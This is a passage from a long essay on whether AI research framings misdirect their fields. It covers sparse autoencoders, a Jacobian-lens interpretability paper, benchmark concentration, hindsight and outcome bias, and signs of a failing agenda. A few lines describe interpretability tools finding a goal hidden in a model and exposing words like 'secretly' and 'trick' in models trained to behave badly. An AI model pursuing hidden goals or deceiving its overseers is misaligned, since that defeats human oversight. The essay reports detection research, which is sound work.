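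In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) defend the tool. They argue that the negative results came from studies where researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or strengthen, and that the tool succeeded when researchers were looking for concepts they didn't yet know. For example, an autoencoder can suggest which themes make people click on a headline, or which concepts a model represents before it writes the second line of a poem.

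They point out that a reconstruction can't contain more information about a concept than the original activation, so it is unsurprising that probes on the original do better. This doesn't fully explain the results, because a representation with less information can still help when there are few training examples. Kantamneni and colleagues tested that case and found no average benefit.

The distinction fits DeepMind's experience. Its team says sparse autoencoders revealed that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or place, and helped find a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model. But sparse autoencoders also need to be compared with other methods when they are used for discovery. Marks reported that searching the training data by meaning also worked well in the hidden-goal experiment. Another member of the DeepMind team compared sparse autoencoders to clustering,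 which groups similar data and can suggest ideas without finding the true structure.

*The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* calls the turn against sparse autoencoders an overcorrection. Tom Henighan made a broader defence in Anthropic's April 2024 updates, comparing superposition to the old theory that heat is an invisible fluid called caloric. The theory was wrong, but Sadi Carnot used it to develop principles of heat engines that engineers still use. The analogy supports continued research, but it doesn't show how to tell in advance which wrong theories will be useful.

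### Understanding or better scores

The pragmatic approach also has critics. Work on a model's internals is slow and expensive, but it now has to outperform cheaper methods. If a well-written prompt performs better, researchers could abandon a project that teaches them how a model works. Over time, the field may come to count only improvement on the chosen tasks, which could replace reconstruction error with another proxy.

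A tool can also be useful without helping people understand the model. Some newer methods train a second language model to describe an activation in words. The description might help an investigator, but it could include reasoning that the activation doesn't contain, and nobody can trace which part of the activation produced which part of the description.

Google DeepMind's team answers that a task can test understanding directly. For example, researchers can predict how changing a prompt or an activation will affect a model, or try to find a hidden goal. The team also accepts research driven by curiosity, but recommends limiting it, ideally to about two weeks, before looking for an objective test.

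One of the team's own examples suggests that this limit could be too short. Researchers working with Jack Lindsey at Anthropic spent a month or two studying, without a clear goal, how a model represents its role as an assistant. They eventually found a pattern they could test as a way to resist jailbreaks. The team acknowledges that Lindsey's group might have found nothing if it had started with a proxy task. The team thinks this group can relax the rules because of its good judgement and early access to new models, which most researchers lack.

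### Anthropic's result of July 2026

The strongest recent support for the ambitious programme comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026. It introduces the Jacobian lens, a way to find directions that make a model more likely to say a particular word, now or later. For each layer, the researchers calculate

J = E[∂h_final/∂h],

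where h is an activation at that layer and h_final is one at the last layer, at the same position in the text or a later one. J is the average effect of a small change in h, taken over positions and 1,000 prompts. To read an activation, they multiply it by J and apply the model's usual final step, which gives a score to every word or part of a word in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring ones are a rough description of what the model has in mind.

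The lens often shows concepts that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. Researchers can change the answer to a two-step question, such as naming the capital of the country that makes champagne, by replacing the unspoken middle step. When they suppressed all the directions the lens identifies, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. In two models trained to behave badly, the lens showed words such as "secretly" and "trick".

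Anthropic invited an outside researcher to review the work. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* found the main scientific claim convincing and reported that the paper's core results also held in Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. The reviewer expected the lens to be moderately useful for suggesting explanations of strange behaviour, but expected it to miss important concepts and raise false alarms.

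These results support part of the original picture, suggesting that models use consistent directions for at least some concepts and that those directions affect what the models do. Anthropic's researchers still describe activations as sums of sparsely active features. But the lens is not a sparse autoencoder, and it doesn't provide a complete list of features. It finds only directions linked to single items in the vocabulary, so it misses most of a model's features, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. The reviewer also noted that the lens finds the quantities a model uses but shows little about how the model computes them.

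The result could also encourage the pragmatists because, according to the review, the lens seems to work well with as few as ten short prompts, whereas a sparse autoencoder needs a large training run.

It is still unclear whether the search for true features misdirected the field. The case for the search would be much stronger if separate methods recovered the same features, including rare ones, and researchers could use them to predict behaviour that simpler methods missed. If larger and better autoencoders kept producing different lists of features, and simple tools found the same problems the autoencoders did, it would be hard to justify treating any of those lists as the model's true features.

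## Why a shared framing lasts, and when that helps

In 2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all trained sparse autoencoders and scored them in similar ways, which let each group build on the others' designs. But if a low reconstruction error was poor evidence that an autoencoder had found real features, all three groups had the same problem, and comparing scores wouldn't have revealed it.

### Shared results and shared errors

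A shared benchmark gives clear signals of progress and lets more people take part. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* that wealthy institutions can pay to collect and label the data for everyone.

A simple calculation shows the cost. Suppose n labs estimate how much a training method reduces a model's rate of harmful answers, then average their estimates. Each lab makes an independent random error with standard deviation σ, and all of them use a test that overstates the reduction by b. The expected squared error of the average is

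b² + σ²/n.

If σ is 5 percentage points, b is 2 and n is 100, the random part of the error shrinks to about 0.5 points, but the average is still about 2 points too high, and adding more labs won't change that. If each lab had built its own test, with independent biases of about 2 points in either direction, the average would typically be off by only about 0.5 points. But comparing the labs' methods would then be much harder, because a difference in their results might come from the tests.

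Persuading a whole field to adopt a framing multiplies its benefits if it is good and its harm if it is bad. *A Social Psychological Model of Scientific Practices* applies this idea to individual findings. A false finding does little harm if everyone ignores it, but once accepted it can misdirect years of work and large grants. The paper's example is the mistaken belief about the role of stress in causing ulcers. A true finding that everyone ignores is also a loss. Clear scores, free data and ready-made software make both good and bad framings easier to spread.

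### Concentration in machine learning

Koch and colleagues measured how far machine learning had concentrated on a few datasets. They used a public catalogue of papers to study 133 research areas, such as image generation, from 2015 to 2020. For each area they calculated the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. If an area has n datasets and papers use dataset i xᵢ times, the coefficient is

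G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n Σᵢ xᵢ),

multiplied by n/(n − 1) to correct for small samples. It is 0 if papers use all the datasets equally and 1 if they use only one.

By 2020 the median area had a coefficient of 0.60. An area with four datasets would have this value if one dataset received 70% of uses and the others 10% each. After allowing for the size and age of each area, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 in five years, though concentration grew more slowly, if at all, in language research. Across the catalogue, datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of 43,140 recorded uses.

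In most areas, researchers had created more datasets than they had borrowed from other areas, but papers used the borrowed ones more, so a lack of alternatives doesn't explain the borrowing. Only 7.49% of image generation papers tested systems on a dataset made for image generation. Koch and colleagues suggest that researchers gain credibility by competing on a dataset that everyone recognises, even when a less familiar one would suit the problem better.

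They also give reasons to expect some concentration. Many people have to use a benchmark before anyone can tell whether it is good, and only a few institutions can afford to collect some kinds of data, such as records from self-driving cars. Counting datasets is also an imperfect way to measure how concentrated framings are. Two groups can use the same photographs to study different questions, and ten datasets can all share one assumption, as the many small-perturbation benchmarks for images did.

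### Large fields and eminent scientists

Two large studies of science in general suggest why established work is hard to displace. Neither focuses on AI or tests whether a field has asked the wrong question.

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers published between 1960 and 2014, in 241 subjects. They compared years in which a subject produced few papers with years in which it produced many:

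| | 1,000 papers a year | 100,000 papers a year |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most-cited papers and the next year's | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Share of new papers that disrupt earlier work | 49% | 13% |

A paper counts as disruptive if later papers tend to cite it without also citing the work it built on. Chu and Evans think that readers with too many papers to read fall back on the ones they already know, and that when many new ideas arrive at once, attention is split among them and none spreads. Even established scholars cited the best-known papers more when their field was publishing more, so loyalty to the ideas of their youth can't be the whole explanation.

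The causal claim is less certain than the pattern. In the *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans concede that a field may grow because its researchers have settled on a fruitful set of ideas. A stable list of famous papers also doesn't necessarily mean that a field has stagnated. The paper that has been the most cited in molecular biology since 1982 describes a method for measuring how much protein a sample contains, which biologists can use whatever question they are studying.

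AI was among the ten largest subjects in the data, so the explanation could apply to machine learning. It fits AI safety poorly, because the agendas there were often tiny and nobody had to choose among 100,000 new papers a year.

A few prominent people may have more influence in such small fields. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied what happened after 452 eminent life scientists died while still active in research. They used a program that groups papers by content to identify 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had worked, and compared them with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive.

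After a scientist died, their former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, relative to the comparison group. Everyone else published 8.6% more papers, and about 38% more in the most-cited 1%. Most of the growth came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before.

The eminent scientists had seldom blocked these newcomers directly. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on US National Institutes of Health grant review panels, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge such a prominent figure. Newcomers also seemed to enter less readily when the scientist's collaborators held influential positions, but the evidence for this is weaker.

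The newcomers mostly worked on the subfield's existing questions, using more recent ideas from elsewhere. The study is therefore better evidence that leading scientists discourage new approaches than that they prevent a change of framing. The newcomers' total output didn't rise, so their papers in the subfield replaced work they would have done in other areas.

In an earlier working paper, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that stars hold on to their position "a bit too long". In the more cautious published version, they acknowledge that gatekeeping may help a young field, because shared assumptions let people build on one another's results. They draw no policy conclusions and warn against applying the findings to fields that are organised differently. Machine learning may be easier for outsiders to enter because they can download the standard benchmarks, although using those benchmarks means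 accepting the framing behind them.

### How a group can give up too soon

A group can abandon a good approach even if nobody is eminent and everyone reasons well. Zollman (2009) studied this with a computer model in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*. In *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016) explain such models using the example of doctors who know how often an old drug works but are unsure about a new one. Each doctor prescribes whichever drug seems better, sees the results, hears some colleagues' results, and updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

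Suppose the old drug works half the time, and the new one works either 60% or 40% of the time. The true rate is 60%, and a doctor gives this a probability of 0.6. The doctor then hears that the new drug worked for only 4 of 10 patients. That result is (0.4/0.6)² = 0.44 times as likely if the true rate is 60% as if it is 40%. The doctor's odds fall from 1.5 to 0.67, which is a probability of 0.4, so the doctor goes back to the old drug.

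A good drug will do this badly or worse in about one in six groups of ten patients. If all the doctors start with the same belief and hear the same result, they all stop prescribing the new drug, and nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. A doctor who hadn't heard the result would keep prescribing it, and so would one whose initial probability was 0.8, since it would fall only to 0.64. Zollman found that either limited communication or strong initial beliefs could keep a group testing an alternative long enough to give it a fair trial, but that with both, the group might never agree.

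Rosenstock and colleagues then showed that limiting communication helps only in a narrow range of hard problems. Zollman had given the better option a success rate of 50.1%, against 50% for the other. With six researchers making 1,000 trials each per round, the advantage of limited communication shrank to about 2% when the better option's rate was 51%, and it effectively disappeared at 53%. At higher rates, limiting communication only slowed the researchers down. Since a real community seldom knows how hard its problem is, Rosenstock and colleagues think it is bad advice to recommend less communication. They still accept Zollman's broader finding that temporary diversity helps. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* adds that diversity can also do harm by delaying agreement on a theory that works.

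Some safety research probably falls within the hard range, because the groups are small and the evidence is weak. But in the model, everyone can see whether a patient recovered. Researchers who share a faulty proxy are like doctors who all use the same broken thermometer. Even if they keep two treatments in use, they will misjudge both. Such a group needs a second way of measuring success as well as a second approach.

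### Dividing 100 researchers between two framings

An invented example shows when concentrating researchers on one framing is worth the risk. A field has 100 researchers and two possible framings, exactly one of which is right. The first is right with probability 0.6. Work on the wrong framing is worth nothing, and work on the right one is worth the square root of the number of people doing it, so each extra person adds less than the last.

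If everyone chooses the first framing, the expected value is 0.6 × √100 = 6. Sharing a framing also lets people share tools and compare results, which multiplies the value by a factor g, giving 6g. If the field divides evenly, 50 people are certain to be on the right framing, and the value is √50 = 7.07. Choosing the same framing is better only if g is greater than 7.07/6, or about 1.18.

The answer depends heavily on the square root. If value grew in proportion to the number of researchers, concentration would be worth 60g and an even split 50, so concentration would win even with no gain from working together. This might be realistic for a large dataset that is of little use until it is nearly complete. The table gives the expected value of four divisions when g is 1:

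| Researchers on each framing | Value grows as the square root | Value grows in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 6.00 | 60.0 |
| 90 and 10 | 6.96 | 58.0 |
| 69 and 31 | 7.21 | 53.8 |
| 50 and 50 | 7.07 | 50.0 |

In the square-root column, the best division is 69 and 31, but moving only ten people to the second framing achieves about four-fifths of the available gain. The other 90 would probably keep most of the benefit of working together. A small minority is therefore useful insurance when returns diminish, and it sacrifices little progress even when they don't. In a field of ten people, however, a similar minority would be one person, who might be unable to make any progress alone.

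Concentrating on one framing also makes more sense when people are more confident that it is right. With the square root and no gain from working together, putting everyone on the first framing is better than an even split if it has more than about a 71% chance of being right. But people who have worked under one framing for years may overestimate that chance. The split also guarantees some progress, whereas concentration has a 40% chance of producing none, which matters if failure would be very harmful.

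Ambition can spread researchers across framings without a planner. *Network Models in Philosophy of Science* (2013), a set of lecture slides, credits the philosopher Philip Kitcher with the idea that scientists who seek fame may do better as a group than those who seek only the truth. Suppose whoever solves the problem first gets all the credit, and everyone on the right framing has an equal chance. With 90 people on the first framing and 10 on the second, each person on the first has a 0.6/90, or 0.7%, chance of winning, and each person on the second has a 0.4/10, or 4%, chance. People would keep switching to the second framing until 60 were on the first and 40 on the second, which gives 7.18, almost the best possible value. But this works only if the field would recognise a success under the second framing. If reviewers give credit only for scores on the first framing's benchmark, an ambitious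 researcher has good reason to stay with the first framing.

### Credit and blame for a framing

How much difference a person makes to a field depends partly on how soon somebody else would have done the same thing. In the memoir *My scientific genealogy and the Toronto ACDC Laboratory, 1988–2022*, a biomedical researcher guesses that others would have discovered the double helix within a year or two of James Watson and Francis Crick. If so, Watson and Crick brought the discovery forward by a year or two, and they can't claim credit for everything biologists have since done with it.

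The same reasoning limits how much blame a person deserves for proposing a misleading framing. Suppose the framing reduces a field's progress by 5 units a year for ten years. If nobody else would have proposed it, the person who did caused the loss of all 50 units. If somebody else would have proposed it a year later, and people would have abandoned it at the same time, the first person caused only the first year's loss of 5 units.

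Many of the disputed framings in AI had obvious attractions, so other researchers would probably have tried them before long if the people who introduced them had not. Chess already had ratings and tournaments, a computer can easily check whether an image lies inside a norm ball, and a classifier produces its probabilities without extra work. Still, researchers might be less likely to arrive independently at a misleading framing than at a good one. DNA has one structure, so people who study it carefully should reach the same answer, whereas there are countless ways to be wrong. A more unusual mistake is less likely to occur to someone else, though it is also less likely to attract followers.

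The early picture of AI as a utility maximizer falls somewhere in between. Anyone could have borrowed the model from economics, but so few people worked on AI risk in the 2000s that Yudkowsky's choice of it probably had an unusually large effect. If he therefore deserves more blame for the picture's faults, he also deserves more credit for the early warnings about instrumental subgoals that were based on it.

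A framing often lasts because of people other than the one who proposed it. Shannon preferred another method to minimax, and Goodfellow co-wrote a critique of the security claims others made for work on small perturbations. The reviewers who accepted papers with such claims and the funders who paid for the work share responsibility for how long that framing lasted. They were also better placed than any single researcher to support an alternative.

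## Hindsight bias in judging a research agenda

People who blame a researcher or funder for a bad framing usually know how the work turned out, which can distort their judgement in two ways. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see a known outcome as more predictable than it was. Outcome bias is judging a decision by its result instead of by what people knew when they made it.

### The war with the Gurkhas

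*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes three experiments with students in Israel. The students read short accounts of unfamiliar events, each with four possible endings. One account was about the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a final sentence that presented one of the endings as true, though for three of these groups it was false. All five groups then estimated from the account how likely each ending had been.

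| Ending | Students told no ending | Students told this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

In all 24 comparisons across the events, being told an ending raised the probability students gave it, by 10.8 percentage points on average. It also changed which facts they thought mattered. The account mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after sharp defeats. Students told of a British victory rated this fact's relevance at 5.8 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.1 among students told of a Gurkha victory.

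Changing one's mind after learning an outcome isn't always a mistake. Fischhoff accepted that someone who had seen several similar wars could learn something from the result of another. The second experiment avoided this difficulty by telling new students an ending and asking them to answer as if they hadn't known it. Their answers should have matched those of students who hadn't been told, but they rated the reported ending 9.2 percentage points more probable on average. In the third experiment, students who knew an ending had to guess how probable uninformed students had rated it, and they guessed 8.7 points too high. But students told to ignore a British victory did so almost perfectly, which Fischhoff attributed to chance.

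Later attempts to replicate the work have had mixed results. FORRT's replication catalogue entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one success and two failures. The successful study, with 890 participants, found an effect of d = 0.60, where d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025) tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference in its main comparisons, though pooling all the comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12.

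The wider literature suggests that hindsight bias is real but modest. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found an average d of 0.39. With an effect of that size, the average person who knows the outcome would score higher than about 65% of those who don't. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, had combined 122 studies and reported a correlation of 0.17, equivalent to a d of about 0.35. Guilbault and colleagues also found that the effect was just as large in studies that tried to reduce the bias, so a critic who tries to allow for hindsight may not succeed.

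In 1977, Paul Slovic and Fischhoff found that the bias also affects how people judge the outcomes of experiments. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists a successful replication with 608 participants and an effect size of d = 0.40. Someone who knows that sparse autoencoders performed worse than linear probes will probably think the warnings of 2024 were clearer than they seemed to researchers who read them that year.

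### Good decisions with bad results

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, tested whether outcomes affect how people judge a decision when they already know the probabilities, so that hindsight can't distort them. They told 20 students about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His doctor decided to operate. On a scale from −3 to 3, the students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Seven of the eight students the researchers questioned afterwards said outcomes shouldn't count, but all seven had shown the bias.

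Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The effect was large (d between 0.77 and 1.1). Among participants who said outcomes shouldn't matter, d was 0.64, though that estimate is less precise.

In another experiment, Baron and Hershey asked people to rate a man's decision to take a sure $200 instead of an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his choice 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. Similarly, critics often judge a research agenda by the later success of its rival. Symbolic AI looks like a worse choice for the 1970s because neural networks eventually worked, although nobody at the time had seen them work at scale.

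Outcomes can still be fair evidence about a decision. Baron and Hershey give the case of a judge who doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, especially if the decision-maker has reason to mislead the judge. People judging research are often in this position. A laboratory may have had private results that should have stopped a project, and the project's failure is a good reason to ask for them.

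### Ten agendas that all fail

Suppose a funder supports ten independent research agendas, each with a 10% chance of success. Each costs $1 million, and a success is worth $30 million. The expected return is $30 million on a cost of $10 million, so every agenda is worth trying. But the chance that all ten fail is

0.9¹⁰ = 0.35.

If a funder backs ten independent projects that each have a 10% chance of success, all ten will fail about one time in three. A critic can then point to ten failures in a row even though the funder chose well.

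A single failure is very weak evidence that choosing a research agenda was a mistake. Suppose an observer thinks an agenda is equally likely to have had a 10% chance of success or none. After it fails, the probability that it was hopeless rises only from 50% to 1/(1 + 0.9), or 53%. Failure would be much stronger evidence against an agenda whose supporters had claimed an 80% chance. If the observer had thought the agenda equally likely to be hopeless or as good as they claimed, the probability that it was hopeless would rise to 83%.

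Longer records are more informative. If an observer thinks it equally likely that the funder picks only good agendas, each with a 10% chance of success, or only hopeless ones, ten failures in a row raise the probability that the agendas were hopeless to 74%. With good agendas, the chance of seeing only failures doesn't fall below 5% until there have been 29.

These figures depend on the agendas being independent. If all ten rest on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being true, and they succeed only if it is true, there is a 90% chance that they all fail. Ten failures are then no more informative than one. Groups that share a framing are closer to this case than to independence, so it would be wrong to count each disappointing paper on sparse autoencoders as separate evidence that the people who chose to study them chose badly.

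### How defenders avoid a verdict

The opposite error is to excuse every agenda, which defenders can do by calling a by-product the real achievement. But nearly every agenda produces a by-product worth mentioning, so producing one is weak evidence that an agenda was well chosen. If 99% of well-chosen agendas and 95% of misdirected ones produced one, learning that an agenda had done so would raise the probability that it was well chosen from 50% to only 51%.

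Defenders can also ask for more time, most often citing neural networks as a precedent. That is a biased sample, because people remember the neglected idea that finally worked and forget the ones that never did. But the request is sometimes reasonable, and others can check it if the defender estimates the yearly chance of success. An agenda with a 10% chance of success each year has a 35% chance of still being unfinished after ten years and a 4% chance after 30. If a defender won't name a rate, or a date by which they would give up, no result can count against their claim.

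A third way to avoid calling an agenda a failure is to judge it by a different aim. Defenders of computer chess, for example, praise it for showing what search could do, although its original aim was to learn how people think.

Outcome bias helps an agenda's defenders as well as its critics. A group that ignored good objections and got lucky will look far-sighted, and less lucky groups may copy its habits. If nobody concludes that an agenda was a mistake, funders can't learn which habits to avoid, and the researchers who took the objections seriously get no credit.

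### A fair procedure

Courts face the same problem. According to *Hindsight Bias* (2012), a review of the research, the law of many countries allows a court to judge a defendant only by what they could reasonably have known at the time, though studies show that hindsight routinely affects such judgements anyway. A similar rule for research would have four steps:

1. *Use only what people knew at the time, or could have checked with reasonable effort.*
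2. *Look for dated objections that named an alternative.*
3. *Value by-products at what a direct effort would have cost.*
4. *State what the same people would probably have done instead, and how much that would have achieved.*

To illustrate the third step, suppose a failed agenda cost $20 million and left behind testing software that now saves the field $50 million. If a team could have built the software directly for $3 million, the agenda deserves $3 million of credit for it, because the field could have had the same savings for that amount. This rule gives too little credit for a discovery that nobody would have known to look for. Hindsight makes such discoveries hard to recognise because they now look obvious.

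The second step also has a weakness, because nearly every agenda has critics, and once it fails, people remember the critic who turned out to be right. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who wrote about Pearl Harbor that a signal is "always crystal clear" after the event. A judge should therefore ask whether the critic gave a reason that people could have tested, and whether critics had raised similar objections to work that succeeded.

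The table applies the procedure to the main cases. The verdicts are judgements, and the last column marks those that have changed or might.

| Framing | First clear objection | Alternative then available | Verdict and confidence | Could it reverse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess as a way to study thinking | Schaeffer and Donskoy, 1989 | Tournaments with strict limits on computation | Misdirected for that aim; fairly high | Partly has, for people whose aim is capable machines |
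| Neural networks as a route to AI | Minsky and Papert, 1969 | Symbolic AI | Not misdirected; high | Has reversed |
| Superintelligence as a utility maximizer, and the mathematics built on it | Open Philanthropy's advisers, 2016 | Safety research on deep learning | Useful warning; the mathematics looks like a failed bet; low | Yes, if AIs start to design their successors |
| Small perturbations as a test of security | Gilmer and colleagues, 2018 | Starting from attacks that people carry out | Good toy problem, misleading as security; fairly high | Partly, if defences carry over to larger changes |
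| Disentanglement without labels | Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1999 | Some supervision, such as pairs of images | Short misdirection; high | Unlikely, because there is a proof |
| Classifier confidence as a test of novelty | Li and colleagues, 2025 | Training on many more classes | Useful tool, oversold; medium | Yes, if larger networks close the gap |
| Trolley problems for self-driving cars | Nyholm and Smids, 2016 | Studying everyday driving | Misdirected public debate more than engineering; medium | Yes, if real dilemmas prove common |
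| RLHF as safety research | An online critic, about 2021 | Waiting for companies to develop it | Undecided; low | Yes, in either direction |
| Benchmarks that track capability as measures of safety | Ren and colleagues, 2024 | Scores that control for general accuracy | Misleading as evidence of safety progress; fairly high | Partly, for comparisons between leading models |
| Sparse autoencoders as a list of true features | Sceptics in a debate, late 2023 | Proxy tasks and simple baselines | Sensible bet, badly measured; medium | Yes, if different methods recover the same features |

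The row on neural networks shows that the procedure can mislead. Minsky and Papert objected early, supported their case with theorems and had an alternative that already worked on some problems. Somebody who applied the four steps in 1975 might well have concluded that multi-layer networks were a misdirection. But the theorems didn't cover those networks, so a careful judge would have recorded low confidence.

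How much individual researchers can be faulted also depends on what had been published when they did their work. Hyvärinen and Pajunen published their result before the work on disentanglement began, so researchers could have found it. The critique of small perturbations dates from 2018, so it is a stronger reason to fault a security claim made in 2019 than one made in 2015. For classifier confidence, the full objection appeared nine years after the baseline, although researchers could have raised it sooner.

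### Recording forecasts in advance

The best protection against hindsight bias is a written record of what people expected. In *Predict science to improve science*, DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt (2019) proposed that researchers routinely collect predictions of their results. They expected this to make results easier to interpret, reduce the bias against publishing null results and improve the design of experiments. On the platform they set up, researchers post surveys of 5 to 15 minutes in which other people predict the findings (Behavioral Scientist, *Solving the Problem of “Obviousness” with Prediction Platforms*).

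A study of lost wallets shows why the record is useful. Researchers handed supposedly lost wallets to strangers and counted how many people tried to return them. Evans, Imai and Toussaert (2025), in *Predicting Social Science Results*, compare the results with economists' forecasts:

| Money in the wallet | Economists' forecast | Actual return rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 39% |
| $13 | 69% | 57% |
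| $94 | 66% | 66% |

A reader who sees only the last column can easily invent a reason why people return fuller wallets. Economists had forecast that the amount of money would make almost no difference.

Forecasts of research results are informative but far from reliable. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, 208 academic experts predicted the effects of 15 treatments, and their average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual effects. But 96% of individual forecasters did worse than the average forecast. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed the first 100 projects on a forecasting platform. These projects had received 53,298 forecasts, and 66 of them had results. The average forecast was again quite predictive, although people overestimated effects. Expertise in a project's field didn't improve accuracy, and more confident forecasters were less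 accurate.

These last two findings count against settling a dispute about an agenda by asking its most confident specialists. It would be better to average forecasts from several people, including some outside the agenda, and lower the result somewhat to allow for optimism. Even that average should be trusted only if it is more accurate than a simple rule. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) found that simple models, including one as crude as predicting that no text message would raise vaccination rates, did at least as well as the experts. Evans and colleagues report correlations of 0.54 for prediction markets and 0.47 for surveys in forecasting whether published findings will replicate.

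Nearly all this evidence comes from social science experiments that finish within a few years. A research agenda may take decades, and its supporters may skew their forecasts to protect their funding. A low forecast also isn't a reason to stop an agenda, since each one in the funder's portfolio deserved a forecast of 10%. But a funder who records such forecasts for many agendas can eventually check whether about a tenth of them succeeded. Funders could start by asking for these forecasts. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and the Russell Sage Foundation already invite recipients of certain grants to post their studies on the Social Science Prediction Platform, according to the platform's newsletters.

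The choice of question matters most. In early 2024 a panel might have accurately predicted how far the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders would fall without learning whether the lower error would be useful. A more useful question would have been whether, by the end of 2025, a probe built on an autoencoder would detect harmful requests better than a linear probe. If most of the panel had said yes, the later negative result would have been a recorded surprise, and nobody could claim that the whole field had seen it coming. A majority of no answers would have given the groups training autoencoders a reason to run the comparison first.

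## Early warning signs of a misdirecting agenda

Recorded forecasts help people judge an agenda fairly after its results are known, but researchers and funders would rather find out whether it is misdirected while they can still change course.

### Lakatos's test and Feyerabend's objection

The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a way to tell a healthy line of research from a failing one. In his account, members of a research programme protect a hard core of claims but are free to change the auxiliary hypotheses around it. If a planet strays from its predicted path, a Newtonian astronomer keeps Newton's laws and looks for another body pulling on it. Lakatos thought this was reasonable, so he didn't count a failed prediction alone against a programme.

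According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Imre Lakatos*, a research programme is progressive if each new version predicts something unexpected and some of these predictions come true. It is degenerating if it predicts nothing new, or if its new predictions keep failing and its members only explain the failures afterwards. Lakatos's example of a progressive programme was Newton's, which Edmond Halley used to predict when and where a comet would return. His example of a degenerating one was Marxism, whose supporters expected revolution in the most industrialized countries and explained afterwards why it had come in Russia.

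Lakatos later accepted his colleague Elie Zahar's refinement that a programme can also get credit for explaining a fact people already know, provided nobody designed the programme to explain it. Einstein's theory of gravity accounted for an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades, but he had developed the theory to solve other problems. Machine learning researchers follow similar reasoning when they test a model on examples left out of its training data.

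The test gives a mixed result for sparse autoencoders. The hard core is the claim that a model's activations are sums of sparsely active features, and the autoencoders' designs are auxiliary. Google DeepMind's team made the new prediction that sparse probes would work better on unfamiliar data, which mostly failed. But autoencoders also revealed things nobody was looking for, such as a model's record of which people and places it can recall facts about.

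Paul Feyerabend, Lakatos's friend and critic, objected that Lakatos's test for degenerating research programmes comes too late to be useful. A programme that looks degenerate may be about to recover, so the test is useful in practice only with a time limit, and any limit is arbitrary: "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" Both men set out their views in Lakatos and Musgrave's 1970 collection, *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*.

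Lakatos's own history of the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, supports the objection. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through it. Hendrik Lorentz explained the result by supposing that objects change size as they move through the ether, and admitted that he couldn't yet test this. A 1902 textbook still described the ether's existence as almost certain. Physicists came to see the experiment as a great negative result only after Einstein had developed a successful alternative.

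Lakatos answered that he was appraising programmes, not advising anyone to leave them. He said scientists could stay with a degenerating programme if they admitted its failures. Feyerabend thought this gave up the point of having standards, as a police force would if it called people criminals but never arrested them. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry considers the problem still open, though one of its authors has attempted an answer on Lakatos's behalf.

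The dilemma is less serious for a funder who has options other than closing an agenda or waiting indefinitely. Such a funder can respond to a warning sign by setting a deadline for a test. A poorly chosen deadline would make one test premature or late, but it wouldn't end a promising agenda.

### Eight signs and how to check them

The costs in this table are rough guesses for a typical machine learning project.

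| Sign | How to check | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Progress shows only on the agenda's own metric | Ask for a result that matters to someone outside the agenda | Hours to ask, weeks if it needs a new experiment |
| A simple baseline does as well | Give a simple method the same data and the same care | Days |
| A random or trivial control passes | Score a program that always gives the same answer, or a tool with random parts | Minutes to days |
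| The intended users ignore the results | Interview ten of them and look for products that use the work | Days |
| Nobody defends the toy assumption any more | Ask for one real case in which it holds | Days |
| The safety score rises with scale alone | Compare scores with capability and training compute across many models | Days, if the scores exist |
| Fixes keep failing on re-test | Pay outsiders to try to break the latest one | Weeks |
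| Nobody can say what result would end the work | Ask the leaders to write one down | An hour |

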